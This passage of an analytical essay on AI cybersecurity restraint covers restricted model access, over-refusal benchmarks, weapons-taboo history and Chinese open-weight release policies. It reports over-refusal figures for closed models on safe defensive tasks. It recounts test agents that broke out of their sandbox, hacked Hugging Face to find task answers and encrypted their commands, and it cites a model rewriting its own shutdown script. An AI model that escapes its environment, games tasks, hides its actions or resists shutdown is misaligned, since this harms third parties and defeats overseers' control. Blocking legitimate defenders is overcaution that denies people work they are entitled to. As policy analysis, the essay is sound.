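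Mythos Preview's partners had a little under five months before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits in Anthropic's tests. Organisations that joined on 2 June had less than three months. This was too short for open-source software. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic disclosed by 22 May, 967 of those flaws would still have lacked a known patch in November. Some of the 967 were probably duplicates, false alarms or flaws fixed without an announcement, and GLM-5.3 would not necessarily find the others, but many maintainers evidently needed more time.

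Attackers study published patches, and models like Mythos can quickly turn them into exploits. Organisations that install updates slowly can therefore be in more danger for a while after a large batch of patches is released than they were before. Anthropic acknowledges this danger and urges software makers to press users to update. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once a patch exists, so it doesn't show how many users are protected.

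The head start gave little protection against the autumn's attacks, which mostly used familiar weaknesses such as forgotten keys. By 9 November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had used. Early fixes may have kept that number low, but attackers also had easier ways to break in.

### A head start by permission

By contrast, OpenAI's trusted access programme gave vetted users permission more than extra skill, because GPT-5.5 was already on sale. Axios reported that the permitted work included finding bugs, studying malware and analysing attacks. These users' advantage over an attacker lasts only until the attacker gets past the public version's filters or finds a substitute.

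Much less is public about what OpenAI's programme has achieved. OpenAI can admit many more people because a dishonest applicant gains a less restricted version of a product they could already buy. In July 2026 it admitted an organisation that OpenAI's own models had just broken into.

### Locked out during a break-in

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that month on ExploitGym, a collection of tasks that require exploiting software flaws. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents running on these models used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the program that supplied their test environment with software, to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, the platform for open-weight models, might store the answers to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands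 on Hugging Face's production systems, took complete control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. The internal research model did most of this.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of language models that sort its security alerts. To find out what the intruder had done, its staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first tried leading commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, so the providers' filters blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. The model also deciphered most of the commands that the agents had encrypted, according to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging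 Face* (2026).

In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face said that using the commercial models "did not work", but did not name them. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the later timeline named Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face also corrected the duration of the campaign. It lasted about four and a half days, two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

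OpenAI (2026) wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the suspicious activity. Its August report dates the alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face went public, and says that OpenAI connected the two events only on 20 July.

The research firm Forrester accurately described the result as "reduced safeguards on the offensive side and restrictive safeguards on the defensive side." OpenAI had removed the attacking models' filters for a test, so the incident doesn't show how well such filters stop criminals, but it does show that they can block a victim during an emergency.

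Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. Hugging Face used a model whose release Joshua Saxe had called a security emergency weeks earlier. It had the hardware and engineers to switch quickly, but a reader of its post asked whether a company without a powerful server could manage with a much smaller model or was stuck.

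Under the substitution formula, a refusal can hurt a defender more than an attacker, because a defender who obeys the terms of service can't bypass the safeguards and can only switch to another model or do without AI. With the invented numbers from the top row of the earlier table, both lose 35 because both switch. If the attacker could bypass the safeguards at a loss of only 3, the attacker would lose 3 and the defender would still lose 35. A defender whose employer or government forbids Chinese models may have no good substitute, and would then lose 80.

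Vetting gives a defender another option and requires some paperwork, but it helps in an emergency only if the defender is approved beforehand. Hugging Face needed an answer within hours, and a background check takes longer than that.

### Ten models and 1,290 requests

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) measured how often filters hinder defenders, using 430 tasks, nearly all based on real published vulnerabilities. It divided each task into separate requests of rising risk. In the analysis phase, a model examines code and explains a flaw. In the proof-of-concept phase, it shows that someone can trigger the flaw, for instance by making the program crash. In the exploit phase, it uses the flaw to take control or steal data.

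Saebo and colleagues counted requests for analysis as safe and requests for exploits as risky. Proofs of concept vary, so three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4 by how much of an attacker's work it would complete. A file that only crashes a program scores 1, and a working break-in script scores 4. The researchers treated scores of 1 and 2 as safe, which gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. They checked this threshold by giving two models finished proofs of concept to develop into exploits. Neither model produced a working exploit from those rated 1, but both succeeded in 26 of 27 cases with those rated 4.

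Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. They also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Of the five, GPT-6 Astra refused the fewest safe requests (28%). It helped with nearly all the analysis but refused every proof of concept, whether dangerous or harmless. Opus 5.5 refused the most safe requests (62%), including every proof of concept and almost half of the requests to find and explain a flaw.

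The other two closed models refused less often but were not much better at distinguishing low-risk from high-risk proofs of concept. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the low-risk ones and 13% of the high-risk ones. Opus 4.8 refused more of the low-risk ones (93%) than the high-risk ones (76%).

The open-weight models refused almost nothing. Out of 1,290 requests, GLM-5.3 refused none, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash five and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro ten. On the tasks whose results the researchers could verify, they succeeded in 62% to 68% of the safe requests and 59% to 64% of the risky ones. SaferAI had found a similar contrast between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7, but did not grade requests by how much they would help an attacker.

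The figures probably overstate the harm to defenders in one respect. Saebo and colleagues stopped and recorded a refusal whenever a provider switched to a weaker model, even though that model might have given a real user a good answer. They also tested each request only once. The line between safe and risky is also unclear, since two experts rating the same proof of concept put it on the same side of the threshold 82% of the time.

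Explaining the purpose of a request didn't help. When the researchers added that they worked on a security team or were testing a client's systems, Opus 5.5 became less willing to do safe work, and GPT-5.6 Terra became more willing to do risky work. Filters and automatic switches produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, rather than the models themselves. This is encouraging for vetted defenders, because a company can loosen a filter for one customer without retraining the model.

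Anthropic had promised to reduce false alarms. When Fable 5 came out in June, one researcher complained that "even asking for a code review" set off its filters, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the company expected to block some harmless requests at first and was working on improvements. Suiche, a researcher at the security start-up Tolmo, found this reasonable and thought it better to start with strict filters and relax them later. Opus 5.5's results suggest that five months later Anthropic was still blocking many harmless requests, at least for customers without special approval.

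### Who is left out

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools for cyber defence. It had 200 partners at the time, at most 0.1% of that number.

Small companies are the largest group without access. A local clinic or a ten-person software firm can't qualify as a partner whose failure could affect 100 million people. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Small firms have no staff to spare for that. Security companies with access can also offer customers something their competitors can't, so an AI company's choice of partners affects who wins business. Axios noted that selective access also lets AI companies earn money from capabilities they describe as too dangerous to sell openly.

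Anthropic replies that it wants to widen access but that no developer has safeguards both strong and precise enough for a general release. In the meantime, small firms benefit from their suppliers' repairs and can use Anthropic's public models, which already find many flaws. This answer is reasonable for firms that run standard software and update it, but it doesn't help those that have to investigate a break-in, or that wrote their own software and get blocked when they ask for a proof of concept.

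Volunteer maintainers, by contrast, complain that they receive more findings than they can handle. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which regularly checks open-source projects for free if their maintainers sign up. VulnCheck objects that the service leaves maintainers to work out which reports are right. The developers of curl, a data-transfer tool used in many other programs, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic says 94.2% of its checked findings prove real. Both figures can be right if maintainers often agree that a bug exists but don't consider it a security problem, or if unchecked reports are much worse than checked ones. Someone has to review the reports in either case, so Anthropic's support for an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers sort through them may do more good than additional findings.

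Defenders outside the United States depend on American politics as well as on Anthropic. They lost access to Mythos in June under the export order, and American organisations got it back first. *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026) cites a WIRED report that links the order partly to SK Telecom, a South Korean Glasswing partner, because US officials worried about its alleged ties to China. Anthropic says it intends to expand much further abroad, but a foreign electricity company that plans its security around Mythos could still lose the model overnight, which is a good reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve.

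Some critics want to drop the restrictions. After the Hugging Face incident, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He cited a developer who said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs for $250 after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. That is only an anecdote, but CyberDualEval's results for open-weight models make it believable. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Neither proposal addresses tasks that open-weight models can't yet perform. Kimi K3, for example, could not produce a complete browser exploit in the governments' tests that month.

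### When restraint leaves defenders better off

Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 flaws in a widely used program, and an open-weight model released five months later can find 600 of them. (The numbers are invented.) If users have installed repairs for 80% of the flaws by then, attackers can find 120 that remain unrepaired. If users have installed repairs for only 12%, the share of disclosed flaws that Anthropic's dashboard lists as patched, attackers can find 528. If everyone had received the restricted model on the same day, attackers could have started on all 1,000 immediately.

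Even the slow defenders are slightly better off in this example, but they also have to protect a list of 880 unrepaired flaws. Anyone who stole it would not need a model to find them. The head start therefore most helps organisations that can repair their own code and deliver updates automatically, as browser makers do. Where volunteers do the repairs, paying people to check reports and write patches would probably achieve more than finding flaws faster.

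Happe and colleagues expect AI to favour attackers in the short term, because defenders have fewer resources for the work they face. Restricted access can offset this disadvantage for a few months at a time if defenders get each new model before comparable open-weight models are released, but a defender who gets access three months late loses most of the benefit.

How much the filters harm everyone else depends on what they block. In July, no open-weight model could reliably build a browser exploit, so refusing to build one denied attackers something useful. Refusing to explain a flaw in November denied them almost nothing, since three open-weight models would explain it and usually attempt the exploit too. Restraint leaves defenders better off on balance when companies limit it to skills that attackers can't yet get elsewhere, and don't wait for an emergency to approve the people who need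 those skills. Anthropic says it aims to let Fable 5 find flaws that other available models can also find, which would meet the first condition, but the model's filters were still much stricter than that.

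## How taboos and signals work when some refuse to join

Defenders lose their head start when another developer publishes a comparable model, so restraint achieves more if other developers adopt it too, but nobody can order all of them to do so. Governments have long faced the same difficulty with weapons, and political scientists have studied how some weapons became off limits even though a few states always refused to cooperate.

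### How a norm spreads

The best-known account, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), divides the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, a few committed people, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who had been at the battle of Solferino in 1859, campaigned for the rule that armies must spare the wounded and medical staff. If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point. The second stage is a cascade, in which early adopters press the others with praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions. Latecomers join because they want to look legitimate, fit in or think well of themselves. In the third stage, the norm becomes a habit and people stop arguing about it.

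Women's suffrage followed this pattern. American campaigners met at Seneca Falls in 1848, but it took until 1930 for 20 countries to give women the vote, all of them under strong pressure at home. In the next 20 years about 48 more followed, even where there was no such pressure.

Finnemore and Sikkink offer two tentative conditions for tipping. First, a norm rarely tips before about a third of all states have adopted it. A third was roughly 20 states in 1930 and about 60 in May 1997, when that many supported a ban on landmines, a few months before the rush to sign it. Second, it matters which states adopt the norm. Some are critical, either because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them or because they carry moral weight, as South Africa did under Nelson Mandela. A country that neither makes nor uses landmines isn't critical to a ban. But not every critical state has to join. The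 landmine norm spread even though the United States refused.

Checking whether a third of developers hold back would be misleading for AI. Suppose twelve developers can build a model that hacks as well as Mythos Preview, and four of them, a third, hold back. The other eight are all critical, since any one of them can publish a model for everyone. Landmines are different because American soldiers who lay a mine in Korea don't give anyone else a weapon. Four developers might be enough to change what the rest regard as normal, but attackers could still download a model if any of the other eight published one.

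Research that Finnemore and Sikkink review also suggests that norms spread more easily when they are clear, when they protect innocent people from bodily harm with a short chain of cause and effect, and when campaigners can connect them to a rule people already accept. A norm against AI help with hacking meets these conditions only in part. A cyberattack on a hospital can injure patients, but between the developer and the patient there is an attacker, a network and perhaps an update that nobody installed. The obvious existing rule is the law against breaking into computers, which favours a norm of no help with crime. That norm is unclear when the same request could come from a security tester or a thief. A ban on publishing models above a fixed level of skill would be clearer once someone had set the level, but fewer people would find it familiar.

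A norm can exist before most people obey it. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in the justifications people give. The United States explained why it had to keep using mines in South Korea, and it would not have needed to if nobody objected to mines. By the same test, a norm against publishing hacking models exists to the extent that developers feel obliged to explain their releases, or to reduce a model's offensive abilities before release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

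### Why the nuclear and chemical taboos held

*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) explains why the world did not come to accept the use of nuclear weapons, although the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff predicted in 1956 that it would as soon as people could get hold of them. The paper defines the nuclear taboo as the belief that using these weapons first is wrong. It distinguishes this belief from the fact that nobody has used them since 1945, because states could also refrain for other reasons, such as fear of retaliation.

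The United States resisted the taboo against using nuclear weapons for years because it wanted to remain free to use them. The pressure for the taboo came largely from a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons. Treaties then gradually restricted the weapons, and each one added a forum in which a leader would have to defend using them. It also helped that the taboo covers every nuclear weapon, including small ones that might do less damage than a conventional bombing raid, so nobody has to judge how large a bomb is too large.

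Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence, the explanation sceptics favour, does not fully explain why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons after 1945. The country had a virtual monopoly on them for about ten years and didn't use them in crises over Berlin, Korea and Indochina. In 1991 it effectively ruled out using them against Iraq, which had none, and one official reportedly said, "We just don't do things like that." Price and Tannenwald accept that deterrence and chance also played a part. Deterrence would provide less support for a norm on AI and hacking, because a developer that publishes a dangerous model need not fear retaliation in kind.

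The chemical taboo is a better guide to what happens after people break a rule. States banned asphyxiating shells at The Hague in 1899, before anyone had developed them, largely because they thought the ban unimportant. Germany released chlorine gas in the First World War, and other armies followed. After the war, the American and British chemical industries exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs, and the resulting alarm led to demands for a new ban. Diplomats could present the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as confirming an old rule. Price and Tannenwald doubt that the diplomats would have agreed to it without the 1899 ban, even though that ban had failed completely in the war.

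Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. But in the Second World War, American forces did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in tunnels and caves, although it would have been very effective and they faced no threat of retaliation. One reason was that widespread disgust had kept armies from preparing to use gas as an ordinary weapon. The taboo could also build on a much older one against poison. *The development of the norm against the use of poison* (Moon, 2008) reports that military manuals invoked this older taboo to distinguish soldierly from criminal conduct.

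Over time, violators stopped disputing the rule itself. Germany had argued that gas was no crueller than artillery, and an American senator opposed the Geneva Protocol, arguing that gas was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of its war, then said it supported the general ban and had acted in self-defence. These denials helped establish that using gas is aberrant, according to BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, a radio segment about Price's research.

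Price doesn't think gas is necessarily a worse way to die. In a 2013 post on Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, he argued that the taboo on gas is important to uphold anyway, and accepted that it makes "conventional" weapons seem normal by comparison. A taboo on AI-written exploits could be useful in the same way, even though exploits written by people do as much damage. It could also make other practices look respectable, such as buying exploits from a broker.

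### How to make restraint believable

Developers are more likely to follow a company's example if they believe the company is sincere. When a company calls its model too dangerous to publish, rivals may suspect it of advertising. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways governments can make their intentions believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that will hurt them if they break it. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, though this also creates a greater risk of war. Nobody bluffs in the model, though people sometimes do in reality, which Fearon acknowledged was a puzzle.

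*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more kinds of cost. The sender pays instalment costs later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. It pays reducible costs at the start and recovers them only by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a message more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low.

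A signal is informative if only a sincere sender would find it worth the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sincere developer gains 50 if others believe it, while one that only wants good publicity gains 20. Observers learn nothing from a gesture that costs 10, because both developers would make it, but only the sincere one would make a gesture that costs 30. A promise costs nothing until the company breaks it, so the penalty for breaking it has to exceed the gain. If the penalty is 40, the company will keep the promise when breaking it would earn 25, but not after a better model raises that to 100.

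*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls this the power shift problem. The paper is about how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A company has the same difficulty if its next model is worth far more than its last. Intentions can also change when new people take over or when existing leaders gain more power. Anthropic's promise to pause, for instance, lasted less than two and a half years.

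In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four kinds of cost to AI. It gave Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude until another company had released a similar product as an example of an instalment cost. The four categories also fit restraint on hacking.

| Measure | Kind of cost | Cheap if | Credible if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing exploit requests | Instalments, as customers leave month by month | Few paying customers want this work | It turns away profitable work, and outsiders can test it |
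| Delaying a release | Mostly sunk, as the lost revenue doesn't come back | The model wasn't ready or was too expensive to run | The model is finished and buyers are waiting |
| Publishing a policy | Tied hands, with no cost until a breach | The company can rewrite it or judge its own compliance | Contracts, laws or outside auditors make a breach expensive |
| Building a vetting system | Reducible, as fees from vetted users repay it | The fees soon exceed the cost | A general release would make the system worthless |

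Withholding Mythos Preview was an ambiguous signal of restraint. Anthropic published a 244-page system card for a model it did not intend to release to the public, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. The company gave up revenue from ordinary customers, but it gained attention and could still earn money from selected partners, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it sacrificed overall. The overly strict filters on Fable 5 may be a clearer signal, because they annoy paying customers every day. But much of the burden falls on honest defenders, which is a serious drawback of signaling restraint this way.

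Among published policies, OpenAI's framework binds the company rather loosely, since one clause lets it relax safeguards after a rival's careless release. Competitors can at least see from the clause, in advance, when the promise ends. An unconditional promise would be a stronger signal, but only if competitors believed the company would keep it while falling behind them.

### Osgood's arms race in reverse

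The psychologist Charles Osgood wanted one side's restraint to prompt the other's. In October 1961 he told a Harvard student group that the great powers were so used to responding to each other's military moves that they might respond to conciliatory ones too, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, he called the strategy GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

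Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes Osgood's rules. One side announces a step in advance, explains that it is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the other to reciprocate in some form. It continues for a considerable time even if the other side does not reciprocate, but takes greater risks only as the other side responds. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains that each step should be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large enough to show that something has changed.

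In June 1963 President Kennedy announced a halt to American nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Five days later the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered an end to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of Kennedy's speech the two sides agreed on a hotline, and soon afterwards they agreed on a treaty against atmospheric tests. By autumn the exchange of concessions was stalling. West Germany objected, an American election year was approaching, and the Soviets had begun to make offers of their own, which put pressure on Washington to respond.

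It is unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. The Belfer Center article describes Kennedy as familiar with the book, and Bidgood, a researcher on nuclear proliferation, found that Kennedy's papers list a copy sent from Michigan. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that he didn't hear of GRIT until decades later. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both sides only months before, so they may have been unusually ready to respond. Bidgood cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT guarantees that a partner who was trustworthy on small matters will remain so as the stakes rise. Osgood's 1980 revision put much more emphasis on protection against betrayal.

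AI developers could follow most of Osgood's rules. Withholding a model is a suitable first step because a company can reverse it at any time, unlike publication. A company could announce that it will hold back a certain skill for 90 days, invite rivals to do the same, and extend the period if they do. But Osgood had two superpowers in mind. With a dozen developers, one that reciprocates may lose customers to a third that doesn't. Chinese developers may also doubt that American restraint is sincere when the US government has put trade restrictions on Z.ai.

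### Three agreements with gaps

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and kept only defensive research. This signaled restraint through a real sacrifice, but a smaller one than it appeared, since officials doubted that germs were useful in battle and the country had nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union joined, and nearly every other state eventually did too, though Israel stayed out.

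The Soviet Union joined the treaty and cheated. During the 1970s it built a huge secret weapons programme, partly inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Ken Alibek, who later helped to run the programme, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Nixon's signal therefore failed to convince some of the people who mattered most, and the treaty provided no inspectors who could have reassured them. But Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat rather than defend germ warfare, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it.

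The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the 1997 landmine treaty, but more than 120 states signed it that December and about 160 belong to it now. Members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines has almost stopped. Even the United States has hardly used such mines since 1991. Petrova, who studied this treaty and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, argues that great-power opposition can help new norms spread when campaigners and leading states work together.

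The landmine norm held less well among members that felt threatened by a non-member. Russia, which never joined the treaty, has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. A careful AI developer faces a milder form of the same pressure when a rival publishes a strong model and wins its customers.

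The agreement closest to AI companies' restraint is the Cybersecurity Tech Accord of April 2018. Microsoft and 33 other companies, including Facebook, Cisco, Oracle and Nokia, promised not to help governments launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and enterprises. More than 150 companies eventually signed. The first signatories did not include Apple, Google, Amazon or any company from China or Russia.

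It is hard to find an attack that the accord prevented. Few of the signatories had sold governments help with attacks before signing, and the accord set no penalty for breaking it. Companies also had to decide largely for themselves who counted as "innocent". Members have issued joint advice on security and, in 2023, principles against firms that sell hacking services to governments. But governments could still use their own hackers and specialised suppliers that had never signed, such as the Israeli spyware company NSO Group. In Fearon's terms, the accord tied its members' hands loosely, because the public would seldom find out if a member broke its word.

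### When the weapon is a file

Nobody can hide a nuclear explosion in a city, and doctors can recognise gas injuries. But an exploit written with AI often looks like one written by a person, so outsiders may not know that an attacker used a model, let alone which one. Releases are easier to check, because everyone can see when a developer publishes model weights, and anyone can test whether a public model refuses a request. A norm about what developers release is therefore easier to monitor than one about how people use models or what a company builds privately for an intelligence service.

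A state that keeps chemical weapons has to manufacture, store and deliver every shell, whereas a published AI model costs almost nothing to copy, so one developer can supply everyone. Restraint among developers therefore resembles a weakest-link good, which depends on the least careful contributor. The landmine treaty did a lot of good with about four fifths of the world's states as members, but if the same share of AI developers held back, attackers might still have a model almost as good as before.

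Armies' lack of preparation for chemical warfare also helped the taboo against it. But governments already prepare for hacking, and many consider it legitimate to break into an adversary's networks. They have been more willing to accept limits on targets than on hacking itself. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the United Nations that states should not violate international law by using cyber operations to damage critical infrastructure.

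### Blame without obedience

That December, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. The charges rested on American criminal law, but governments condemning the attacks could also point to a rule that Russia had accepted. So a norm can help people decide what counts as wrong and who owes an explanation, even when someone breaks it.

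Norms can also influence legal liability, and a court can require a precaution before a third of an industry has adopted it. In 1928 two American tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Only one company in the coastal trade regularly supplied its tugs with radios at the time. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

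A victim of an AI-assisted attack might similarly argue that Anthropic's handling of Mythos shows what a careful developer does with such a model. But a radio was cheap and would have worked, whereas users can easily remove the refusals from a published model. The victim would therefore have to argue that a careful developer would have left out the hacking skill or kept the weights private. The developer could reply that the attacker would simply have used another model, and each new open release makes that reply more convincing.

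Blame can also lead people to act without a court order. Autumn-27, for example, withdrew Artex after reports of abuse, but copies were already circulating. Developers who expect to be blamed have a reason to hold back before they publish, when they can still keep copies from spreading.

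## How open-weight developers began to hold back in 2026

Between August and December 2026, four Chinese open-weight developers held something back or promised to. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3, Moonshot left hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, DeepSeek wrote rules for deciding which weights to publish, and MiniMax reduced the hacking ability of its new model, M4. Critics of American restraint usually expect Chinese open-weight developers to undercut it.

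### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August but withheld the weights for about two weeks to finish its safety work, then published them in full. That work did little to limit hacking. The published model refused nothing in CyberDualEval, and within days people were sharing copies with the remaining refusals removed.

The delay was also too short to give defenders a useful head start, since patching a serious flaw takes about that long, and users then have to install the update.

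Withholding the weights for a short time does an open-weight developer little harm and may even bring in money. Until customers can run the model themselves or find a cheaper host, they have to buy access from the developer. Moonshot left a similar interval when it opened K3.1 Pro to users on 23 October and promised, in its launch post on the Kimi website, to release the weights by 4 November, 12 days later. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the length of a delay whether a company is testing for safety or selling access. They could learn more by testing the hosted model on the first day and the published weights later, to see what the company had changed in between.

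### What Moonshot left out

Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The company said it did not want the open release to push the limits of what freely available models can do.

Moonshot also published figures showing how much the cuts lowered the model's performance. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%, so the released version kept about five sixths of the gain over K3.

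The cut denied attackers even less than that, because they could use DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash instead. Moonshot reported that V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, 4.8 points below the unfiltered Kimi.

The cut doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which matters more for long attacks. If an attack needs three exploits in a row and each succeeds independently at these rates, the unfiltered version would complete it 74% of the time, the released version 53% and K3 4%. Attackers can often retry, though, which would narrow the difference.

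Moonshot probably made the cut too late to remove much more. In its launch post, it describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. K3 had already learned whatever its pretraining text contained about hacking, so Moonshot could only leave material out of the later stage. That stage also included reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields, some of which, like programming, overlap with hacking.

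Anyone can test the released weights, but outsiders can't check the 90.5% figure, because Moonshot never released the unfiltered version and designed the test itself. A company that wanted credit for restraint could exaggerate how good its model would have been without the filtering.

The UK's AI Security Institute later found that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at taking over simulated networks, the first open-weight model to do so. This suggests that Moonshot failed in its aim of not pushing the limits of free models, though the result is consistent with its account of the training data. It is also consistent with Moonshot's admission that K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already ahead of Mythos 5. Perhaps the cut hardly affected the planning and persistence needed to take over networks, or perhaps the unfiltered version would have beaten Mythos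 5. The institute could check by testing both versions, if Moonshot allowed it. It did not compare K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 at developing exploits, where the cut should have had the most effect.

Most of Moonshot's customers probably didn't notice the cut. The company reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. The cut is permanent for the published version unless someone trains the skill back in, and few criminals have the hardware to retrain a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters.

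### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of the conditions under which it would withhold a model, though it has not withheld one. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), hosting a model and publishing its weights now require separate approvals, so DeepSeek may consider a model safe to run on its own servers but too dangerous to publish.

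The company assesses the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. For each risk, it compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model of the time and with leading closed models. It rates each risk separately because a model that is mediocre overall may still be unusually good at hacking.

| Level | Ability in one area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
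|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | The same approval, and a documented safety margin below the red line |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. If a model comes too close to it, the company can pause the release, choose a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

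Before deciding whether to publish a model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters that protect its hosted service. A week before the policy came out, the research organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off.

DeepSeek has given up almost nothing under the policy so far. Its Flash models, which attackers using the hacking program Artex favoured in the autumn, remain free to download. Keeping to the policy could become harder later. Webster points out that Chinese start-ups have too few chips to serve many users while also training their next models. If DeepSeek kept a popular model's weights private, it would have to run the model for all its users itself. Keeping to the policy would then be much stronger evidence of restraint than it is now, but DeepSeek would also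 have more reason to abandon it.

Outsiders will be able to check only part of DeepSeek's review process. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, policy, product and other teams, and invites outside experts when it considers this necessary. DeepSeek therefore mostly judges itself, though it promises to keep the people who test models independent of those who release them. With each new model, it will publish a statement of the risks it examined and its reasons for releasing the model. But the policy sets no numerical limits, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish the full analysis of a safety margin.

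Liu doubts that such promises will hold when safety conflicts with profit. Outsiders can at least download what an open-weight company publishes. If DeepSeek rated a dangerous model L1, any competent laboratory could test the weights and report the danger, though only after their release.

### MiniMax's two editions

MiniMax launched M4 on the day DeepSeek published its policy. The model has 2.74 trillion parameters, and MiniMax places it at the frontier of both Chinese and open-source models in its launch post. The company also admits that M4 is well behind the best foreign models, according to *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков* (Antipov, 2026).

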